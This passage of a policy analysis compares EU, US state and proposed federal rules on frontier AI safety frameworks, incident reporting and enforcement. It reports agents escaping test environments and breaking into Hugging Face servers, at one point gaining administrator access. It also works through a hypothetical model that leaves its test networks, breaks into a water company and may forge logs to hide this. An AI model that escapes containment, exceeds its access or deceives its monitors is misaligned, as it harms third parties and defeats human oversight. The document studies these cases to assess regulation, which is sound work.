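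The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The Commission used its powers for the first time in August. It demanded information on safety, cybersecurity and copyright from leading developers (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

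That is a lot of material for a regulator as small as the AI Office. Earlier in 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can also consult a panel of independent scientists, which the Commission called to a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

The summer's breaches then became the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security,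 external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether any victims were in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

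Even this limited progress is more than the American agreements have produced. The White House task force can ask Anthropic for an explanation, but the AI Office can fine the company for giving an incorrect or misleading one. But more than four months after the Hugging Face breach became public, the Commission had not yet opened a formal case.

### Does the Act cover research?

Both sets of breaches happened during tests, and the Act exempts research. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that legal experts therefore dispute whether the Act applies.

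The companies could rely on two provisions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, so it has a strong argument for exemption. It could also quote the AI Office, which wrote in its 2024 invitation that the rules do not cover models "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping" before release.

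The Commission could argue that the company's testing falls outside the exemption because Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the servers at Hugging Face were real. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission would have a better case against any model that was already on the market when the company tested it, because the exemption ends when a model is released.

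The Commission could also examine the companies' duties for the models they sell, rather than for the escaped models. The Act requires companies to test the models they sell and reduce the risks. If a company's test environment is so insecure that models can escape, the Commission could argue that the company is not managing those risks properly. People familiar with the case similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

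In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written before any of this happened, Pistillo (2025) found four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, then checked them against the exemptions. He is a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour. He thought the exemption for scientific research particularly complex, but argued that the exemptions and the Act's general scope can complement each other. Under such a reading, a laboratory experiment could stay exempt, while a developer that used the same model in its everyday business would have to follow the rules.

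That distinction would be hard to apply at an AI company, where research is part of everyday business and an unreleased model may write much of its successor's code. OpenAI's own conduct also suggests that the AI Act may apply. According to Euractiv, the company had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. It may have done so only as a precaution, and reporting an incident does not concede that the law required the report.

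## State laws that turn company frameworks into legal duties

California, New York and Illinois took the frameworks that companies were already writing for themselves and made them legally binding, whereas the EU had outsiders help write a code for developers to follow. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws work in much the same way. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, which can punish the developer for departing from the framework or lying about it. But the developer still decides most of what the framework requires. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, said it "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field.

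### What California requires

The California law is Senate Bill 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train such models do not need a framework, but they must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release.

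A large developer's framework must address ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The framework covers catastrophic risks, in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

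With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives officials some information about unreleased models, which the White House's August framework largely does not provide.

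SB 53 also covers late rewrites like Larkfield's change from five networks to eight. Larkfield wouldn't need permission, but it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the model might be released before the public saw the justification. A prosecutor could argue that the old version still bound Larkfield until the new one was published, so a cautious company would publish before releasing the model. The state could then challenge the new threshold only if Larkfield had been dishonest about it.

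### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, was much more ambitious. It would have required developers to test some models for safety before release. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would also have created a Board of Frontier Models, let officials update the definition of a covered model, and required outside audits from 2028.

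Legislators softened SB 1047 in August 2024 by replacing possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowing the attorney general's powers, according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI and other large technology companies still opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

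He also convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by academics and policy experts. The group published a draft report in March 2025 for public comment and the final version in June. The report recommended an approach called "trust, but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders have ways to check. Senator Scott Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, until then a narrower bill, into a transparency bill for the largest developers, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

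Three civil society groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53. They wanted a bill that could cover large developers and avoid another veto. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that developers still lobbied against parts of it, though more quietly than in 2024. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's code as meeting California's requirements.

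Analyses by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in July and September 2025, and another from the California Legislature, show how much the bill changed in its last months:

| Subject | Earlier in 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
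| People harmed in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change the definition of a large developer | Attorney general | Legislature, on official advice |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

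Most of these changes favoured developers, but the lower victim threshold disadvantaged them. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee attributed the loss of audits and the higher revenue threshold to opposition. The sponsors kept the duty to follow the published framework, the part of the law that gives a company's promises legal force. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states.

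### How New York and Illinois followed

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the result a substantial overhaul that closely follows SB 53.

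The amendment made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. The act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the amendment also replaced a better definition of an incident. The original bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesman for its author told the San Francisco Public Press that these could include events that had not yet hurt anyone. The amended act uses California's definition, which mostly requires injury or enormous damage. Less than four months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, causing limited financial harm and no injuries.

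Illinois went further than California by requiring an independent audit of each large developer's compliance every year from 2028. Wiener had twice failed to get audits into law. The Illinois act, SB 315, passed with bipartisan support and became law in July 2026. It also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the three laws.

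| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency and the attorney general |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Yearly from 2028 |
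| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | Yes, with a state hotline |
| Duties for which federal rules can stand in | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, risk reduction and audits |

In California, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk notes that New York's attorney general shares enforcement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office will have dedicated staff to supervise AI companies, whereas California's emergency office mainly receives their reports.

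The clauses in the last row of the table make it easier to fit the state laws into a common framework. If a federal agency adopts reporting rules that are at least as strict, a state can accept the federal report in place of the one its own law requires. Under the Illinois act, officials must list any federal rules that impose "substantially equivalent (or stricter)" requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. States defer voluntarily under these clauses, whereas preemption would override state law even if the federal rule were weaker.

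SB 53 also requires a company to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The planned Standards Authority could therefore influence what companies write in their legally binding frameworks, even if it never gained legal powers. But a company could probably comply by explaining why it did not follow a particular standard, because SB 53 only requires it to describe its approach.

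### A break-in under the three laws

Suppose Larkfield earned $2 billion in 2026 and trained its newest model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company has added a promise to its framework that an employee will watch every hacking test. On the morning of Monday 4 January 2027, its staff discover that over the weekend the model left the twenty simulated networks and broke into the real computers of a water company, where it copied some maintenance records. No employee was watching. Nobody was hurt, and the repairs will cost $200,000.

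Larkfield first has to decide whether this was a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
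- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to draw out does not count.

The first three do not apply, because Larkfield's weights are safe, nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The answer therefore depends on how the model got out. If it found and used an open internet connection and left an accurate record in the logs, Larkfield could reasonably conclude that there was no deception. Even though its model had broken into a water company, Larkfield would then not owe an incident report to any of the three states.

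Larkfield would have a harder decision if the model forged its logs to hide the connection. Forging logs looks like deception, but the test was meant to measure hacking. The company would still have to judge whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Its lawyers could argue that the damage was modest, and the state could reply that the law was written for models that attack water companies and hide the evidence.

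Suppose that the lawyers take until Friday 8 January to conclude that Larkfield must report. The deadlines would be:

| State | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | When Larkfield knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, arguably Monday morning | Thursday 7 January |
| New York | When Larkfield determines that an incident occurred, on Friday | Monday 11 January |
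| California | When Larkfield discovers the incident, on Monday | Tuesday 19 January |

This account of the Illinois rule comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The account of New York's rule follows Hochul's signing memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both states allow 72 hours, but Larkfield might miss the Illinois deadline before its lawyers had even started counting the 72 hours for New York. A sensible company would send all three reports by Thursday. If the break-in threatened someone's life, for example by interfering with water treatment, Illinois and California would both require Larkfield to warn the police or another safety authority within 24 hours.

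Larkfield's report to California would be short. The form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. Larkfield would not have to explain how the model escaped or why nobody was monitoring it. The report would also be exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists could not demand a copy.

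Larkfield promised in its framework to watch every test, and SB 53 requires it to comply with the framework. Leaving a test unwatched would therefore have broken California law, even if Larkfield never had to report the break-in. If it then stated publicly that an employee had watched every test, it could also face a penalty for a false statement, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. New York's act has very similar rules, and Illinois requires large developers to implement the frameworks they publish.

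California could fine Larkfield at most $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of its revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the limit would be 3%. California would also need to find out about the violation. An employee, legally protected against retaliation, might tell the attorney general, or the company might admit it. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could notice that the test records didn't name an observer. Until then, a company that kept quiet would have a good chance of escaping punishment.

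### The Hugging Face breach in court

California officials reached much the same conclusion about the real case. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The breach was the most serious incident yet known at an AI developer, and SB 53 was the country's first law on such incidents.

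The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how carefully it tested its models, and of endangering the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, and wants OpenAI to surrender profits and pay $2,500 per violation.

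The state would need to prove 400 violations at that rate to reach the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But under the older laws, a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53 provides for fines. The state also does not have to show that the breach fits SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

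The complaint also shows how little the state had learned through the reporting rules. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. Bonta's office had to use subpoenas to investigate, and says it received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that the case singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's and Meta's incidents partly support that reply, although other companies' failures would hardly excuse OpenAI if it misled the public.

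A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its computer-access law, and does not mention SB 53. The group wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing its agents to enter other people's computers without permission. A separate 2025 California law can help the group because it stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

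Both lawsuits therefore rely mainly on laws that apply to any business. No public court case has yet tested SB 53's own provisions, so nobody knows how a judge would decide whether a company had followed its framework.

### Do the laws reward vague frameworks?

Critics worry that a law enforcing a company's own promises will lead companies to promise less. Larkfield might have a rival, Fernhill, which promises in its framework only that it will not release a model with "unacceptable" hacking ability. If both companies release models that break into six networks, Larkfield could owe the state $1 million for violating its published limit of five, even though that precise limit was more useful to the public than Fernhill's promise. Fernhill can say that it considered six acceptable.

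SB 53 does little to prevent this. A company has to describe its approach to each of the ten subjects, but the Assembly committee's September analysis says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company must write something about thresholds to comply with the law, but something weak would probably be enough. The ban on misleading statements could apply to a deliberately vague framework, but the state would have to show that it misled readers.

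In February 2026 critics alleged that OpenAI had released a model without following the steps its framework required for the model's risk rating. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, complained that OpenAI had neither admitted a breach nor updated the plan before the release. The wording may have been unclear, but OpenAI wrote it and could have fixed it.

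The same problem arose after the Hugging Face breach. The founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level in the company's framework. OpenAI did not say whether they had. The answer mattered legally because SB 53 obliges OpenAI to keep its promise to halt development at that level.

It is harder to show that the laws have made frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues had already criticized frameworks as imprecise in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The timing fits the critics' theory, but Anthropic cited competition as the reason and added Risk Reports in the same revision. The maximum fine of $1 million also seems too small to make a company of that size rewrite its policy. Its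 lawyers might worry more about private lawsuits that quote the framework.

Illinois's audits will help with only part of the problem. An auditor can easily check whether Larkfield respected a limit of five networks. But Fernhill would pass if the auditor could confirm that somebody had judged the model acceptable. The audit would be more useful if the auditor had to publish a list of the promises that were too vague to check.

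Legislators could instead require every company to state measurable thresholds, as the EU's code does for its signatories. They could leave the numbers to the companies, which could then still correct a threshold that proved unworkable. The critics are right about the incentive, and such a rule would remove much of it. Even without one, the state laws are better than voluntary frameworks alone, because a company can no longer quietly ignore a specific promise or abandon its framework.

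### The push to widen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the request.

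Larkfield's break-in would probably count under OpenAI's proposal if the maintenance records were confidential. An incident in which a model shut down a water company's pumps without copying anything might not count, although it could do much more harm.

Arnold and Llerena would go further than this, requiring companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security, even if nobody has been harmed. They would also let an agency adjust the definition of a reportable event as people learn more. California's legislators removed a similar power over the definition of a large developer from SB 53. To limit the work of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. They warn that if a company has to report only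 what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them. This objection applies to SB 53's quarterly summaries, since they cover "any assessment" that the company has made.

OpenAI's request came in the last days of California's 2026 legislative session. Legislators introduced new bills on 7 December, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. One, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 and has the Speaker of the Assembly as a co-author, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Another, SB 27, would let the state limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research and possibly how fast their models' abilities advance. If SB 27 passed, California would set some limits itself, as well as enforcing those that developers chose.

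## Attempts at a federal statute in Congress

Congress could replace the three state laws with one national rule, or leave them in force and set a federal minimum. By early December 2026 it had done neither, although members of both parties had written bills, some of which went well beyond California's law.

### The attempts of 2025

The first major attempt would have preempted state AI laws without setting federal safety rules. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

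Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, kept pressing for federal rules to end what he called a chaotic patchwork, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Dario Amodei called a ten-year override "too blunt" and wanted Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk.

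In September 2025 two other senators, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department run compulsory tests of the most powerful models. The fine for refusing to comply would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to Cruz's committee. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that a year later the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote.

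### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on education, the workforce and much else. It would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this ban could override the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the draft.

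Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier models. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, citing the breach as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

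The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a framework; have a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
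| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

Developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for them. If they required a measurable threshold, Fernhill's promise to avoid "unacceptable" hacking ability would no longer be enough. Larkfield could still raise its limit from five networks to eight if it published a justification within 30 days.

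The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Its definition includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover both Larkfield's break-in at the water company and the Hugging Face breach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a three-month violation could cost a company about $90 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million.

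Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary would license private verification organisations and could revoke their licences. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing, even though the companies they check hire them.

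The standard they would apply is more worrying. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would probably save 500 lives through medical research, but has a one in a thousand chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so on a simple count the model passes. Many people would refuse that trade, and they would have more reason to if the developer supplied the estimate of 500.

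The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer was still training it or using it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Developers could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

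The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and money but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could then change the law to cover it.

The bill was still waiting in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

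### The objection of 29 September

On the day of the accord, while technology executives were having lunch with Trump, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Under that procedure, one senator's objection is enough to stop a bill. Cruz objected, and Warner said he would keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

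Under the bill described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. For most incidents, California's existing 15-day deadline is stricter.

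Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the state laws, and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He had a point about procedure, because the bill did not yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it. But Cruz chairs the committee that could have given an AI safety bill a proper hearing.

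The failure is weak evidence of how a normal vote would have gone. Two weeks earlier, a bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to require an emergency off switch under the companies' own control had also failed. He too had sought unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Senators from both parties were meanwhile working on a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-September negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Cruz said he was working on a catastrophic risk bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But on the morning of Warner's attempt, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall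 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks had stalled.

### The November framework paper

In November a short, unsigned policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposed that the government set the thresholds instead of the companies. It draws on existing US rules for nuclear material and dangerous germs, under which the government defines levels of hazard and each level has its own required safeguards.

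The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the levels for AI together with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. The government would then set the number of networks, so Larkfield could no longer choose between five and eight.

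Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and buildings. The paper compares them to officials who oversee large banks and Pentagon staff who watch weapons being built in contractors' factories. They would review safeguards during development but have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

The sanctions are the least developed part. Companies that knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems' safety "could face civil liability and penalties". The paper puts this under AI for military and intelligence use, so it is unclear how far it would apply to a model sold to the public. The paper also does not explain whether an examiner who found weak safeguards could stop a release. Six months is very little time for so many agencies to agree on a scale, since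 Anthropic, working alone, has struggled to define one threshold for automated AI research.

### The bills of December

There were three more proposals by 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat; and a draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations, and the government could block a dangerous model.

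| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who inspects | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers, above a federal minimum | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Daily fines; suspension in an emergency |
| Warner's bill | A safety board in the Commerce Department | The board, from 45 days before release | Enforceable standards; Roll Call lists no fines |
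| November paper | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | Civil liability and penalties for concealing risks |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | The government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | A block on release; liability for harm to others |

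The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for in November. It would let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if the president signed it in March 2027. By comparison, OpenAI put Astra on sale less than four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical.

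### What preemption is worth

Unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

Developers have practical reasons to want one national rule. After its break-in, Larkfield had to work out three deadlines that started at different times, and more states could add their own. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry but must be "a unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing. A federal law that did not preempt state laws would add a fourth set of rules for Larkfield.

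On the other side, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and minimum federal requirements that states could add to. It urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

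Their fear is reasonable even if the federal law looks strong when it passes. Under the July bill, an official chosen by the Commerce Secretary would write the minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A later administration that disliked regulation could weaken those requirements, and the states, having given up their powers for good, could not fill the gap.

The July bill offered states some concessions. State attorneys general could receive companies' reports if they chose to, and could enforce the federal fines. States would also keep their general laws, probably including those that California used to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Congress could also make any override of state law expire, as the June draft did after three years, or apply it only where the federal rule is at least as strict. States have already accepted a similar condition for incident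 reports.

Trahan faced considerable pushback over preemption in June. By December her bill no longer included the preemption clause, and Obernolte was no longer formally on it, though she said they were still talking. It is not publicly known whether he stayed off because of preemption. But the episode fits the problem that a preemption clause attracts Republicans and developers but drives away many Democrats and campaign groups, while removing it has the opposite effect.

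### The case for waiting, and Microsoft's reply

After the White House lunch, Speaker Mike Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel". He did not commit to a bill and instead praised the industry's own principles. When a reporter asked Trump why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already described consensus as elusive and the president as opposed to regulation.

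Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Kennedy called passing an AI bill "impossible" before the midterms, and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

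Cruz also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, in which American rules might slow the United States. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted to start with rules that the industry thought it could work under, perhaps with some form of certification. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for the largest share sales in history would put safety before their share price.

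In December Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, argued in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) that the government should test the most advanced models before release and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory under the rule of law". The company reasons that these models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that developers lack. For example, a government that knows how a particular weapon works can check whether a model gives away the crucial step.

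Microsoft also proposes that Congress create powers in advance and let officials use them in stages, which would address legislators' worry about fixing rules too early. Officials would start by requesting information and extra tests. If a danger grew, they could require safeguards and eventually restrict access to computing power. Limits on autonomous AI research would tighten as human involvement falls. Legislators would need to agree on who decides and by what process, but they would not have to predict what models can do in 2028. The proposal would not satisfy Cruz, who already thought Warner's board had too much authority.

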